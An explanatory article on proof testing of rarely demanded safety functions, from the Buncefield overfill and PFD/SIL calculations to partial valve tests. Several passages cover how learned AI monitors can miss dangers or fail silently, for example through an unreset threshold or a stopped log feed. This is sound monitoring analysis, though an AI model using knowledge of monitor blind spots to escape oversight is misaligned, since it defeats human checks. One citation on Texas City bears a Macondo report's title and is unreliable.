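# Testing safety functions that act only on demand, from plant shutdown systems to AI monitors

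## Why a safeguard that rarely acts can fail without anyone noticing

A safety function is an action that brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specified danger arises. Examples include a sprinkler opening in a fire and a valve cutting off the fuel to an overheating boiler. Engineers call the event that requires the action a demand. Some safety functions face demands every day, but many go years without one, and during that time a broken function looks the same as a working one. Operators of chemical plants and oil terminals therefore estimate the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that a function will not act when a demand comes, and run periodic proof tests to find faults that normal operation does not reveal. Developers of AI systems now have a similar problem with monitors, which are programs that examine what an AI system receives or does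 and raise an alarm at signs of danger.

### The overfilling of Tank 912

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil storage depot in Hertfordshire, England. *Buncefield*, published in 2011 after the criminal trials, is the fullest official account of what followed. It was produced by the COMAH Competent Authority, through which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency jointly regulate major accident hazards.

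The tank held 6 million litres and had two instruments to prevent overfilling. An automatic gauge measured the level, displayed it in the control room and triggered alarms at three successive heights. Above the highest of these, an independent high-level switch was meant to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines without waiting for the staff. At 03:05 on the Sunday the gauge stuck, and its reading stayed below all three alarm heights while the tank kept filling. The supervisors relied on the alarms and had no other prompt to check the level. The high-level switch did not act either, and about 1.4 million more litres flowed in, at about 550 cubic metres an hour, before petrol began to spill from vents in the roof at 05:37.

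A vapour cloud spread until it was about 360 metres across. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The blast injured over 40 people and killed nobody. Investigators thought the harm could have been worse if the neighbouring industrial estate had not been nearly empty. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days.

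The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, when the tank came back into service after maintenance. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. Sometimes they called in the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, whose staff never found the cause. Nobody recorded any of the 14 occasions in the site's defects log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was sticking.

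The switch had given no such warning. It was nearly new, having been fitted to Tank 912 on 1 July 2004. Its maker, TAV Engineering, had built in a check lever so that staff could test it without filling the tank to the top. In normal service, the floating lid on the petrol would rise and lift a suspended weight, raising a magnet that would operate a reed switch, a small electrical contact that responds to a magnetic field. To test the switch, staff lifted the lever from its horizontal position, which also raised the magnet and set off the alarm.

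The lever could also drop below the horizontal. The lower position was for tanks where the switch had to detect a low level, and it had no use on Tank 912. With the lever down, the rising lid could not operate the switch. A padlock should have held the lever horizontal, but Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device, and they installed the switch without it. After the periodic tests they left the lever unsecured, either already in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

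Testing did not expose the fault because the tester first lifted the lever, which temporarily removed the fault. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), first issued in July 2006, warned other sites that a switch in this state could appear to work normally when tested but fail to work in service. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reports in its *Loss Prevention Bulletin* that the switch passed its maintenance tests, but the operating staff had no confidence in it. Buncefield is one example of a wider problem in which tests leave a safeguard disabled.

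### Sensor, logic, final element

Engineers describe this type of protective system as a chain in which a sensor takes a measurement, logic determines whether action is needed, and a final element carries it out. On Tank 912, the weight, magnet and reed switch formed the sensor, the alarm and shutdown circuits provided the logic, and the pipeline valves were the final elements. The board that supervised the Buncefield investigation used the same division in its recommendations. Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes* reported that the board wanted overfill protection to consist of level detection, logic or control equipment, and a means of stopping the flow, all fully independent of the tank gauge.

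When no part has a duplicate, the function fails if any one part fails. One lever in the wrong position was enough to stop the function from working, whatever the condition of the circuits and valves.

IEC 61511, the international standard for protective systems in the process industries, uses the word "demand" without formally defining it. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, suggest reading it as a predefined process state or event that requires a response from the function. On Tank 912, the demand came when the petrol reached the height of the switch, some time before the spill. A demand need not lead to an accident. If the switch had worked, the valves would have closed and the only result would have been a log entry.

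How often a safeguard is needed depends largely on the equipment and people that are meant to act before it. At Buncefield the switch should have been needed only if the gauge or the people using it failed. But throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s and storage space was short, so supervisors at times let the petrol rise to the highest gauge alarm and occasionally past it, which brought it closer to the switch. The COMAH Competent Authority describes how the unreliable gauge made the site rely more on the switch, which was itself frequently inoperable and so increased the site's reliance on the gauge. Nobody in management had examined the two weaknesses together.

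### Which failures show themselves

A driver uses the brakes dozens of times on an ordinary trip. If the pads wear thin or the fluid leaks, the pedal feels different or the car takes longer to stop, so the driver usually notices before the brakes fail. A shutdown valve on a pipeline, by contrast, may stand open for years. Corrosion can seize its stem during that time, but fluid still flows through the open valve normally, so only trying to close it will reveal the fault.

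Tank 912 had both kinds of device. Staff used the gauge on every delivery, so they could see on the screen when it stuck. The failure on 11 December was a failure to act on that known fault. Routine filling did not involve the switch.

Engineers classify failures by how they affect the safety function and whether anything reveals them. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* separates safe failures, which may trip the plant when nothing is wrong, from dangerous failures, which may prevent the system from acting when it should. If a valve needs current to stay open, a broken wire in its circuit is a safe failure. The valve closes, production stops and someone looks for the cause. Such spurious activations reveal the fault, but they cost money, and frequent ones tempt operators to bypass the safeguard.

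A dangerous failure is called a dangerous detected failure if the system's automatic self-checks reveal it, and a dangerous undetected failure, or hidden failure for short, if they do not. IEC 61511 defines the proof test as a periodic test to detect "dangerous hidden failures" so that a repair can restore the system.

*Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) gives a worked example of 750 identical devices used for ten years, with 52 assumed failures, of which 38 are safe and 14 dangerous. Over those 7,500 device-years, there is one dangerous failure about every 540 device-years. A site with ten such devices would have its first one after more than 50 years on average. Engineers could spend their whole careers there without seeing one, which is why estimates of failure rates draw on large pooled populations and seldom on one site's experience.

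### What self-diagnosis can reach

Automatic diagnostics detect some failures that would otherwise stay hidden. Electronics can check many times an hour that a sensor's signal is within its possible range, compare two sensors that should agree, or verify the contents of their own memory. Later versions of the Buncefield gauge system could raise an alarm when the measured level did not match the filling data. That feature would have alerted the control room to a reading that stayed still during a delivery. Lundteigen and colleagues conclude that detected dangerous failures add relatively little to a function's unreliability, provided that the diagnostics are effective and that either somebody repairs the device promptly or the system forces the process into a safe state in time.

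Self-diagnosis can check only what is observable without performing the function. A circuit can confirm that power reaches a valve's actuator, but not that the valve will travel all the way and seal against the flow. Checking that requires moving the valve, and closing it stops the plant. The check lever caused a related problem. With the lever down, the switch was in the same normal electrical state as it would be for a tank with room to spare, so a self-check had no anomaly to detect.

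Lundteigen and colleagues consider a simple chain of one sensor, one logic unit and one valve. They use hypothetical rates of undetected dangerous failure that they describe as close to handbook values: 1 per million hours for the sensor, 0.1 for the logic unit and 3 for the valve. At these rates, the valve, where self-diagnosis is weakest, accounts for about 73 per cent of the total and the logic unit for about 2 per cent.

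Diagnostics don't help when a safety function was never there. The control screen at Buncefield displayed a red emergency stop button that should have closed the valves at the side of every tank, but nobody had ever connected it. Some supervisors did not know this, and the contractor had never tested the button.

### What a quiet record is worth

When there is no demand on a shutdown valve, it does nothing, whether it works or has seized. Years without incident are therefore no evidence that a safeguard works if no demand arose in that time.

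An accident-free record is only slightly more informative when demands may have gone unrecorded. Suppose demands arrive at random, once every 20 years on average, and every unmet demand causes an accident. A safeguard that has never worked then has a 61 per cent chance of ten years without an accident (e<sup>−0.5</sup>, the probability that no demand arrives), compared with 100 per cent for a safeguard that always works. Ten accident-free years therefore raise the odds that the safeguard always works, rather than never works, by a factor of only 1.65, so someone who began with serious doubts should still have them.

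As HSE explains, the probability of an undetected dangerous failure grows over time until someone discovers and repairs the fault, and engineers calculate that growth from the failure rate and the interval between tests. A long period without activations or tests is therefore, if anything, a reason for less confidence. A quiet record does show that the function has not been tripping spuriously, which operators value for other reasons.

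A successful response to a demand tests the real chain under real conditions. Lundteigen and colleagues recommend giving such responses some credit alongside regular proof tests. This credit is useful only where demands are fairly frequent.

### Demand modes and safety integrity levels

Most of the vocabulary here comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries. They distinguish three modes of operation.

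- In low-demand mode the function acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year.
- In high-demand mode it also acts only on demand, but demands come more than once a year.
- In continuous mode it keeps the process in a safe state as part of normal operation, so a dangerous failure can lead to harm without any separate triggering event.

The once-a-year line is a convention. Under the 1998 edition of IEC 61508, as Lundteigen and colleagues describe it, a function also had to undergo at least two proof tests in the average period between demands to count as low-demand. That rule made practical sense, because periodic testing protects people only if a test is likely to find the fault before the next demand occurs. In the revision of IEC 61508 now in progress, the draft definitions in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*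 (2025) list the low, high and continuous modes as separate terms.

Engineers express the reliability of continuous functions as the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour, and that of low-demand functions as the average PFD. The standards divide average PFD values into four bands called safety integrity levels (SIL). Green and Bell list the bands with the corresponding risk reduction factor, which is one divided by the PFD. The last column below converts the PFD into time.

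| SIL | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor | Average time per year unable to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 3.7 to 37 days |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 8.8 hours to 3.7 days |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 minutes to 8.8 hours |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 5 to 53 minutes |

The times are averages over many functions and many years. With a PFD of 0.01, about one in 100 similar valves would fail to close at a randomly chosen moment, and nobody would know which. It does not mean that every valve is out of action for a few days each year. IEC 61508 does not allow a designer to claim fewer than one failure in 100,000 demands, which is the top of the scale.

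Multiplying the PFD by the demand rate gives the frequency of unmet demands. With one demand every ten years and a PFD of 0.01, an unmet demand occurs about once in 1,000 years. The demand rate therefore matters as much as the equipment. Lundteigen and colleagues give the example of a pressure-relief function on a gas flare system, backed up by a mechanical safety element. For the same hazard and tolerated accident frequency, the function needs a PFD of 0.005 (SIL 2) at two demands a year and 0.0005 (SIL 3) at 20 a year.

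### When nothing wears out

A learned monitor is a detector trained on data, or a language model given instructions, that flags dangerous inputs or behaviour. It scores each item, such as a message to a chatbot or a command that an AI agent is about to run, and gives higher scores to items that look more dangerous. The developers choose a threshold, and any item that scores at or above it raises an alarm. A miss is a dangerous item that raises no alarm, and a false alarm is a harmless item that raises one. Suppose a monitor examines 100 dangerous items and 10,000 harmless ones. One threshold might flag 90 of the dangerous items and 50 of the harmless ones, for a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. A lower threshold might cut the misses from 10 to 4 but raise the false alarms from 50 to 400. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other,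 so reducing both requires a better detector.

Plant engineers call a miss a dangerous failure on demand and a false alarm a spurious activation. Valves fail through wear, as seals harden and springs weaken, and engineers can estimate the failure rate of similar valves from records. Code and trained models do not wear, and instead fail because of design faults, changes in their inputs, or changes somebody makes to the configuration.

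IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures from systematic failures and classes all software failures as systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics of software failure, argues that probability still has a place in the analysis of software, though some readers have inferred otherwise from the standard's classification. A program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time, but which input arrives next may well be a matter of chance. The probability of failure therefore depends on both the program and its demand profile, which is the kinds of demand that occur and how often each occurs. If the profile shifts, the probability changes even if the code stays the same. The same holds for a learned monitor, except that a language model that samples its output at random may also flag an item on one run and pass it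 on the next.

This changes what "failed" means. A seized valve will miss every demand until somebody repairs it, but a monitor that is running normally can miss one kind of attack and catch another a second later. The chapter goes further, arguing that if PFD means the share of time a function is unavailable, software that restarts between demands has an average PFD of zero however often it gives the wrong answer. That reading is strict, because the notes to the standard's definition also count failures caused by the demand itself, which arguably include a wrong answer to a particular input. Still, the argument is a good reason not to apply a SIL figure to a monitor as though it meant the same thing there.

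Hardware, like software, can fail without wearing out, as the switch on Tank 912 at Buncefield did. The switch was 17 months old, and the investigators did not trace its failure to a worn part. It failed because its design included a useless and dangerous lever position, its supplier did not explain the padlock, and its configuration changed after tests. TAV responded by adding a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal. A failure rate from a component handbook would not have accounted for any of these causes. The closest equivalents in a learned monitor are a threshold that somebody altered for a trial and never reset, or a feed of logs that has stopped arriving. Without logs, the monitor raises no alarms, and its dashboard looks the same as on a day without danger.

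The standards have only begun to deal with learned components. The third edition of IEC 61508, on which voting is due to close on 13 November 2026, clarifies how artificial intelligence, human factors and security fit within the standard, according to its scope statement (IEC, 2026). Its requirements on these subjects cover only the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers users to outside guidance for anything further.

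## How the chance of failure grows between tests

The basic formula for the PFD uses the rate of hidden failures and the interval between tests, and can be derived in a few lines. It must be extended to account for faults that tests miss and for duplicated equipment that fails together, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the failure rate.

### The formula for one channel

A channel is a set of equipment that can perform the safety function by itself, such as a level sensor, a logic unit and a shutdown valve. Suppose that hidden failures arise in a working channel at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of a failure in the next hour is then the same whether the channel has been in service for a week or for ten years. The channel survives each hour with a probability of about 1 − λ, and so survives t hours with a probability of about (1 − λ)<sup>t</sup>. For small λ this is almost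 exactly e<sup>−λt</sup>. The probability that the channel has failed within t hours of its last test is therefore:

PFD(t) = 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>

When λt is small, this is close to λt itself. Green and Bell use the shortcut for values below 0.1, where it overstates the exact figure by 5 per cent at most. The probability then rises in a straight line from zero, just after a test, to λτ at the end of a test interval of τ hours. The average height of such a line is half its final height:

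Average PFD = λτ/2

Following a single fault gives the same answer. The fault is equally likely to arise at any point in the test interval, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Such faults arise λ times an hour, and multiplying this rate by the average hidden time gives the mean share of the interval for which the function is out of action. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* also defines the average PFD as this share.

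If a channel has a λ of 0.000002 per hour, or one hidden failure in about 57 years, and the crew tests it every year (8,760 hours), then λτ is 0.0175 and the average PFD is 0.0088, which falls in the SIL 2 band. If demands come once in five years on average, or 0.2 a year, the expected frequency of unprotected events is 0.2 × 0.0088 per year, or about one in 570 years.

Almost every test of this channel will find nothing wrong. Using the same failure rate, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that, on average, about 56 yearly tests will pass before the first one fails. At a site with 25 such components, the crew can expect a failed test roughly every two years.

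### The saw-tooth curve

Plotted over several years, the PFD forms a sawtooth. It climbs to 0.0174 by the end of each year, then drops to zero once the crew has tested the channel and repaired any fault.

The SIL depends on the average PFD. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) point out in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* that a function can meet its target on average while exceeding it just before each test. The example channel's PFD rises above 0.01, the upper limit of SIL 2, about seven months after a test and stays above it for the remaining five months. Over many years, this variation does not change the expected number of accidents, provided that demands are equally likely at any time of year. If all demands came in the last month before the test, the relevant PFD would be about 0.017, nearly twice the average.

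Shortening τ lowers the PFD without any new equipment, and lengthening τ raises it. Green and Bell calculate that a system with a λ of 0.0000016 per hour has an average PFD of 0.007 if it is tested every year, 0.014 if every two years and 0.07 if every ten. The channel in the example stays within SIL 2 only if τ is below 10,000 hours (a little under 14 months). If the maintenance department regularly does the yearly test two months late, the function is therefore only SIL 1, even if it was designed for SIL 2. Testing much more often also has drawbacks, because tests take the function out of service and can introduce faults.

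### Faults that the regular test misses

So far every test has found every hidden failure. Real tests rarely do, often because the crew cannot reproduce the conditions of a real demand. Let C be the test coverage, the share of hidden failures that the regular test reveals, and let T be the interval between overhauls that find everything. The channel then has two streams of faults, each with its own interval, and their contributions add:

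Average PFD = C × λτ/2 + (1 − C) × λT/2

Suppose the yearly test of the example channel finds 90 per cent of faults, and only an overhaul every ten years finds the rest. The first term is 0.0079 and the second 0.0088, for a total of 0.0166. The channel is now only SIL 1, and the expected frequency of unprotected events has nearly doubled, to one in 300 years. The 10 per cent of faults that the yearly test misses contribute more to the total than the other 90 per cent, because they stay hidden ten times as long.

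| Coverage of yearly test | From faults the yearly test reveals | From faults only the overhaul reveals | Average PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.0088 |
| 90% | 0.0079 | 0.0088 | 0.0166 |
| 70% | 0.0061 | 0.0263 | 0.0324 |
| 50% | 0.0044 | 0.0438 | 0.0482 |

Repeating the same test more often helps little. With monthly tests at 90 per cent coverage, the average PFD would be 0.0094, slightly worse than with a perfect yearly test. To get back into SIL 2 with yearly tests, the operator would have to overhaul the channel about every 2.4 years or raise the coverage above 98 per cent.

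*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK regulator HSE, makes the same point with a shutdown valve that the crew can test fully only when the plant stops, once every four years. The valve's hidden failures have a total rate of 0.016 a year, which gives an average PFD of 0.032. A partial-stroke test moves the valve only part of the way so that production can continue. It reveals a stuck valve or a solenoid that fails to vent, but not a valve that stops short of closing fully or leaks when closed. The faults it can find account for 0.009 of the 0.016. Running the partial test every three months cuts the average PFD to 0.015. Even an hourly test would leave 0.014, from faults that can be found only at the four-yearly shutdown. HSE warns that the failure rates are only illustrative.

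HSE also gives a rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. If the regular test is only partial, the relevant interval is the time between full tests. The example channel faces 0.2 demands a year, so the product is a tolerable 0.2 for its yearly test but 2 for its ten-yearly overhaul, which is much too high. With an average of two demands between overhauls, if the yearly test misses a fault, an accident is likely to expose it before the next overhaul does.

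In that region the formula also overstates the risk, because it counts every demand that occurs during the fault, although the crew would presumably repair the channel after the first. With that repair included, the expected frequency is closer to one unprotected event in 400 years than one in 300. In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) found a similar effect in a two-channel model. The standard PFD formulas remained usable but became very conservative as demands grew more frequent.

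### Two channels and their common causes

Operators who need a lower PFD than one channel can give often install a second channel, so that either can do the job alone. The function then fails only if both channels have failed. If the failures are independent, the probability that both have failed at time t is (λt)², and the average over the test interval is (λτ)²/3. In the example, again with perfect yearly tests, this average is 0.00010. Squaring the single-channel average would give 0.00008, which is too low because the chance of failure peaks in both channels at the same time, just before the tests.

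The calculated reduction from 0.0088 to 0.00010 is too optimistic, because some causes disable both channels together. Both sensors may sit in the same corrosive liquid, or the same technician may miscalibrate both. The usual way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each channel's hidden failures affects both channels at once. Lundteigen and Rausand treat these common cause failures as one extra component with a failure rate of βλ and no backup, which adds βλτ/2 to the average PFD.

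With β at 5 per cent, the added term is 0.00044, more than four times the contribution from independent failures. The total is 0.00054, which is within SIL 3, and an unprotected event is expected about once in 9,300 years, compared with about once in 49,000 years if the failures were fully independent. Strictly, the independent term should use the remaining 95 per cent of λ, but that changes the total by only 2 per cent.

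β therefore matters more than almost any other property of a redundant system. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) gives a β of 10 per cent for level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is. Its β values are based on about 12,000 maintenance notifications from the field. With a β of 10 per cent, the two-channel system would have an average PFD of 0.00098, barely inside SIL 3.

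A third channel adds little protection in the simple beta-factor model, because the model assumes that a common cause disables all the channels. The PDS method, which the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF maintains with oil companies, equipment makers and consultants, does not make this assumption. *On industrial practices and use of the PDS method* (Lundteigen, 2016) explains that β in this method is the probability that a second channel fails given that one has, and that a common cause may leave the third working. The method multiplies the common-cause term by a factor that depends on the arrangement. Ottermo and colleagues list the factor as 1 for two channels of which one must work, 0.5 for three of which one must work, and 2 for three of which two must work. Plants often choose the last arrangement because a false signal from one channel cannot stop production.

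| Arrangement, with β = 5% | Independent failures | Total, simple model | Total, PDS method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two must work | 0.00010 | 0.00054 | 0.00054 |
| One of three must work | 0.000001 | 0.00044 | 0.00022 |
| Two of three must work | 0.00031 | 0.00075 | 0.0012 |

For the equipment in the last row, the simple model gives SIL 3 and the PDS method gives SIL 2. An event that disables exactly two of the three channels is enough to defeat this arrangement, but the simple model doesn't include such events. The PDS method seems more realistic, although its factors depend on assumptions about how often a failure of two channels spreads to a third.

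### Staggered and uneven tests

When the crew tests both channels on the same day, their chances of failure rise together. If it tests one in January and the other in July, one channel has always been tested fairly recently when the other is most likely to have failed. Testing the channels half an interval apart reduces the independent term by 37.5 per cent, from (λτ)²/3 to 5(λτ)²/24. That alone would lower the example's total only from 0.00054 to 0.00050.

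The larger benefit is that the crew now has a chance every six months to find a common-cause fault, one that disables both channels, because a test of either channel can reveal it. Repairing the tested channel is enough to restore the function, so the common-cause term halves and the total drops to about 0.00028. If the crew repairs the channel tested in January and leaves the other until July, the function has no backup for six months, but this adds only about 0.000002 to the average PFD.

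Operators can also vary the spacing of partial tests. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, studied a system that feeds nitrogen into a space to keep the oxygen too low for a fire but high enough for people to breathe. Six transmitters measure the oxygen, and the system needs only two of them to work. The crew fully tests all six once a year and partially tests them every three months, with visual inspections and some electronic checks. From assumed records of 16 failures found in partial tests and 35 in full tests, they estimated that a partial test reveals 42 per cent of faults.

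Without partial tests the average PFD was 0.0103. Three evenly spaced partial tests a year reduced it to 0.00206. Brissaud and colleagues then optimised the dates of the three tests, moving them to 4.8, 7.8 and 10.1 months after the full test. This lowered the average PFD by about another 10 per cent, to 0.00187, and the highest value during the year by more than 25 per cent, at no extra cost. Later tests help more in this system because faults that the partial tests miss build up over the year. The function fails only when at least five transmitters are down, so failure is most likely in the final months.

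The gain from uneven spacing depends on the redundancy. For a single channel, even spacing is best under the same equations. Brissaud and colleagues also left out common-cause failures, which would probably cancel the improvement. If 5 per cent of failures affected all six transmitters together, they would contribute about 0.009 to the average PFD, far more than everything else. They would behave like the failures of a single channel, so uneven spacing would increase their contribution by about 0.0002, as much as it saves on the independent failures.

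### Where the assumptions break down

A constant λ is convenient because a channel that passes its test is then as good as new. A channel that wears can pass its test and still be more likely than a new one to fail in the coming year. Suppose that the failure rate of the example channel rises in proportion to its age but still averages 0.000002 per hour over ten years. With perfect yearly tests, its average PFD would be about 0.0006 in the first year and 0.016 in the tenth. It would rise above the SIL 2 band in the seventh year. Hauge and colleagues accept the constant rate as a simplification that may not suit some types of equipment.

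The formula also treats repair as instant and complete. If the plant keeps running without protection while a crew repairs the channel, the average PFD rises by λ times the mean repair time. A week-long repair adds only 0.0003 in the example. But for a safety valve deep in a subsea well, Lundteigen and Rausand assume a month's wait for a suitable rig. At the valve's failure rate of 0.000008 per hour, that wait adds 0.0058. Repair time matters even more in redundant systems. If the crew in the example took both channels out of service for a month whenever either had failed, repairs would add 0.0029, over five times the PFD from all hidden failures. Leaving the healthy channel in service, or stopping the plant, avoids most or all of this increase.

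Multiplying the PFD by the demand rate is valid only if demands and faults are independent, and often they share a cause. A power cut may upset the process and also disable the logic that should respond, and vibration from a failing pump can damage a sensor mounted nearby. Suppose that one demand in 100 comes from an event that also disables the example channel. The expected frequency of unprotected events then rises from one in 570 years to about one in 270. This dependence affects only 1 per cent of demands but adds about as many unprotected events as all the random failures together cause, and no proof test would reveal it.

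The most uncertain input is usually λ. Ottermo and colleagues collected operating records from 54 oil and gas facilities, mostly offshore in Norway. Equipment experts and operating staff had reviewed and classified thousands of maintenance notifications from these facilities by hand. Level transmitters at nine facilities had 57 dangerous undetected failures in 30 million hours, an average of 1.9 per million hours, but the rates at individual facilities ranged from 1.1 to 7.2. With a yearly test, the transmitter alone would have an average PFD of 0.005 at the lowest rate and 0.032 at the highest, so a designer who used the average rate could be wrong by a whole SIL band.

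Part of that spread is chance, since the highest rate comes from only two failures, and part reflects differences in the measuring task. Ottermo and colleagues observed 0.7 failures per million hours for displacer transmitters, which use a weight hanging in the liquid and are common in simple storage tanks. They observed 3.2 for transmitters that infer the level from a difference in pressure, which can give wrong readings when the liquid's density varies. The overall average had nearly doubled from 1.0 in the handbook's 2013 edition, mainly because the new edition drew on more operating data and because level measurement is difficult in complex applications.

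Manufacturers' failure rates tend to be lower than those seen in operation. According to Hauge and colleagues, analyses based on near-perfect operating conditions often give rates at least ten times lower, partly because they leave out failures that the maker attributes to the user. A λ ten times lower would move the example channel from SIL 2 to SIL 3 on paper.

A site can check the failure rate used in its calculations against its own test results, but these accumulate slowly. Ten channels like the one in the example, observed for five years, would have a 42 per cent chance of showing no failures. Even if their true failure rate were twice as high, the chance would still be 17 per cent. Green and Bell recommend dividing failures by operating time only when there have been more than ten failures, and otherwise using a statistical method that allows for small samples. They say a site should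 generally change the rate in its calculations only if its own experience is worse. This is sensible because a short record without failures is weak evidence, and a run of failures is much stronger.

### Failures that no test reveals

The formula does not cover design faults. The rate λ describes faults that arise during service, and τ limits how long they last. A valve whose actuator is too weak to close it against full pressure has had that fault since installation. It may close correctly at every test, when the pressure is low, and the probability that this fault makes it fail in a real demand stays the same between tests and after them.

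Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate the contribution of random hardware failures only, and are meant to prevent systematic ones through good practice in design, installation and operation. Hauge and colleagues acknowledge that this is because the rates of systematic failures are hard to predict and vary between applications, but they argue for including them in the calculation. Systematic failures can be the largest contributor to the chance of failure, and failure rates from field records already include some of them. The standard's treatment of common causes also quantifies some. Leaving out the rest makes the calculated risk reduction higher than the plant will achieve.

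The PDS method divides systematic failures according to whether a test would reveal them. A detector that someone left in override after the last test, or a valve blocked by ice-like hydrates, will show up at the next test, so the method counts such failures in λ. Failures that only a real demand would expose go into a separate term, P<sub>TIF</sub>, the probability of a test independent failure. They include an error in updated software, or blocked inlets on a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas through a separate port. Hauge and colleagues call the sum the critical safety unavailability (CSU):

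CSU = average PFD + P<sub>TIF</sub>

Lundteigen reports that analysts usually set P<sub>TIF</sub> at 0.0005 for a single component, and describes it as a pragmatic measure with little theoretical basis. If the example channel is treated as one component, adding this value raises the total only from 0.0088 to 0.0093. With monthly tests, the PFD would fall to 0.0007 and P<sub>TIF</sub> would make up two fifths of the total.

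Lundteigen also gives the alternative of treating the same failures as imperfect coverage, with the two-term formula above. At 90 per cent coverage with a ten-year overhaul, missed faults add 0.0079 to the result in the example, 16 times as much as the fixed value. The coverage formula suits faults that accumulate with wear, such as a valve seat that slowly begins to leak, while the fixed term suits faults that were there from the start. The size of the fixed term should come from knowledge of the particular design and test. If staff left the check lever down after one test in ten on a switch like Tank 912's, where lifting the lever for the test hides the fault, P<sub>TIF</sub> would be 0.1, or 200 times the usual figure.

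## What a test can miss

A proof test subjects a safety function to an artificial demand. It reveals a fault only if that demand reaches the faulty part and stresses it as a real demand would, so the coverage figure in a PFD calculation depends on what the test crew does. Engineers know about some gaps in coverage and accept them, but others were discovered only after an accident.

### Building a proof test

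The designer of a test begins by listing every way the function could fail to act. Control Global's *SIS* (2018), a guide to test coverage, recommends that the list run from the sensor to the final element and include blocked sensing lines, corrosion, erosion and sticking. These problems depend on each plant's fluids and conditions, so the manufacturer's figures do not account for them.

Each failure on the list needs a stimulus that would expose it. For a level alarm, the best stimulus is rising liquid. At BP's Texas City refinery, technicians tested a critical high-level alarm every six months, typically by pushing its float up with a metal rod. In 2005, liquid overfilled the drum that the alarm was protecting, the alarm did not sound, and the refinery had a major explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) reports that the float had a defect,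 which the tests had missed because the rod, rather than liquid, raised the float. The alarm's maker had recommended testing it by raising the liquid level in the float's chamber. The check lever at Buncefield hid a fault in much the same way.

The effect of the stimulus should then travel all the way to the final element. Crews often test the parts separately because it is easier, but this can miss faults in the links between them. Suppose that a level transmitter sends 4 to 20 milliamps to represent 0 to 10 metres of liquid, but the programmer of the logic unit took the range to be 0 to 8 metres. To close the inlet valve at 7 metres, the logic is therefore set to trip at 18 milliamps. Each part passes its own test, because the transmitter sends the right current for every level, the logic trips at its setting, and the valve closes on command. But the transmitter does not send 18 milliamps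 until the liquid reaches 8.75 metres, so if the tank overflows at 8 metres, the logic will never trip. Raising the level in an end-to-end test would expose the error. If that is impractical, the separate tests have to overlap so that each connection is covered by at least one of them.

The crew also needs pass criteria, such as a maximum closing time and leakage rate for a valve, and should record the equipment's condition before repairing anything. A technician who finds a valve stiff may be tempted to work it loose, time the second stroke and record a pass. The valve then works, but the record doesn't show that it might have failed a real demand that morning. If technicians did this with a third of the faults they found, a failure rate calculated from their records would be a third too low. According to the Chemical Safety Board, a record may include the date, the tester's name, the equipment's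 serial number, a description of the test, the result compared with the criteria, and any action needed.

Analysts commonly estimate coverage by assigning a percentage to each failure mode or test step and adding up the results. According to Control Global, the total is usually an educated guess. It also advises designers to walk through the procedure with the technicians, because a long or confusing test makes mistakes more likely.

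### Moving a valve part of the way

Shutdown valves are especially hard to test fully because closing one stops the plant. A partial-stroke test keeps the plant running by moving the valve only a short distance, often 10 to 20 per cent of its travel. This is enough to reveal a seized stem or a failed solenoid.

A valve is hardest to move late in its closing stroke. While it is still almost fully open, the pressure is about the same on both sides. As it closes, the pressure difference grows and presses the moving part against its seat, which increases friction. Debris or wear near the closed position may also stop the valve before it closes fully. Even a full-stroke test doesn't show whether the valve can close against pressure if the crew performs it during a shutdown with no pressure in the pipe.

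| Fault | Partial stroke | Full stroke without pressure | Full closure under pressure, with leakage measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized stem or failed solenoid | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Valve stops short of closing | Missed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Actuator too weak against the pressure | Missed | Missed | Revealed |
| Damaged seat that leaks when closed | Missed | Missed | Revealed |

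Kriescher (2025), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, gives typical valve test intervals of six months for partial strokes and one year for full strokes. He estimated test coverage from records of valve failures, from a conventional analysis of each component's failure modes, and from a fuzzy-logic model that represents the vagueness of expert judgement. The last two estimates differed by up to 3 per cent for a full stroke and up to 22 per cent for a partial stroke. Kriescher suggests, based on the fuzzy model's results, that operators could double both intervals. That seems premature when the choice of method alone changes the partial-stroke estimate so much, and he says that future studies should validate the model further.

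### Five reasons why faults stay hidden

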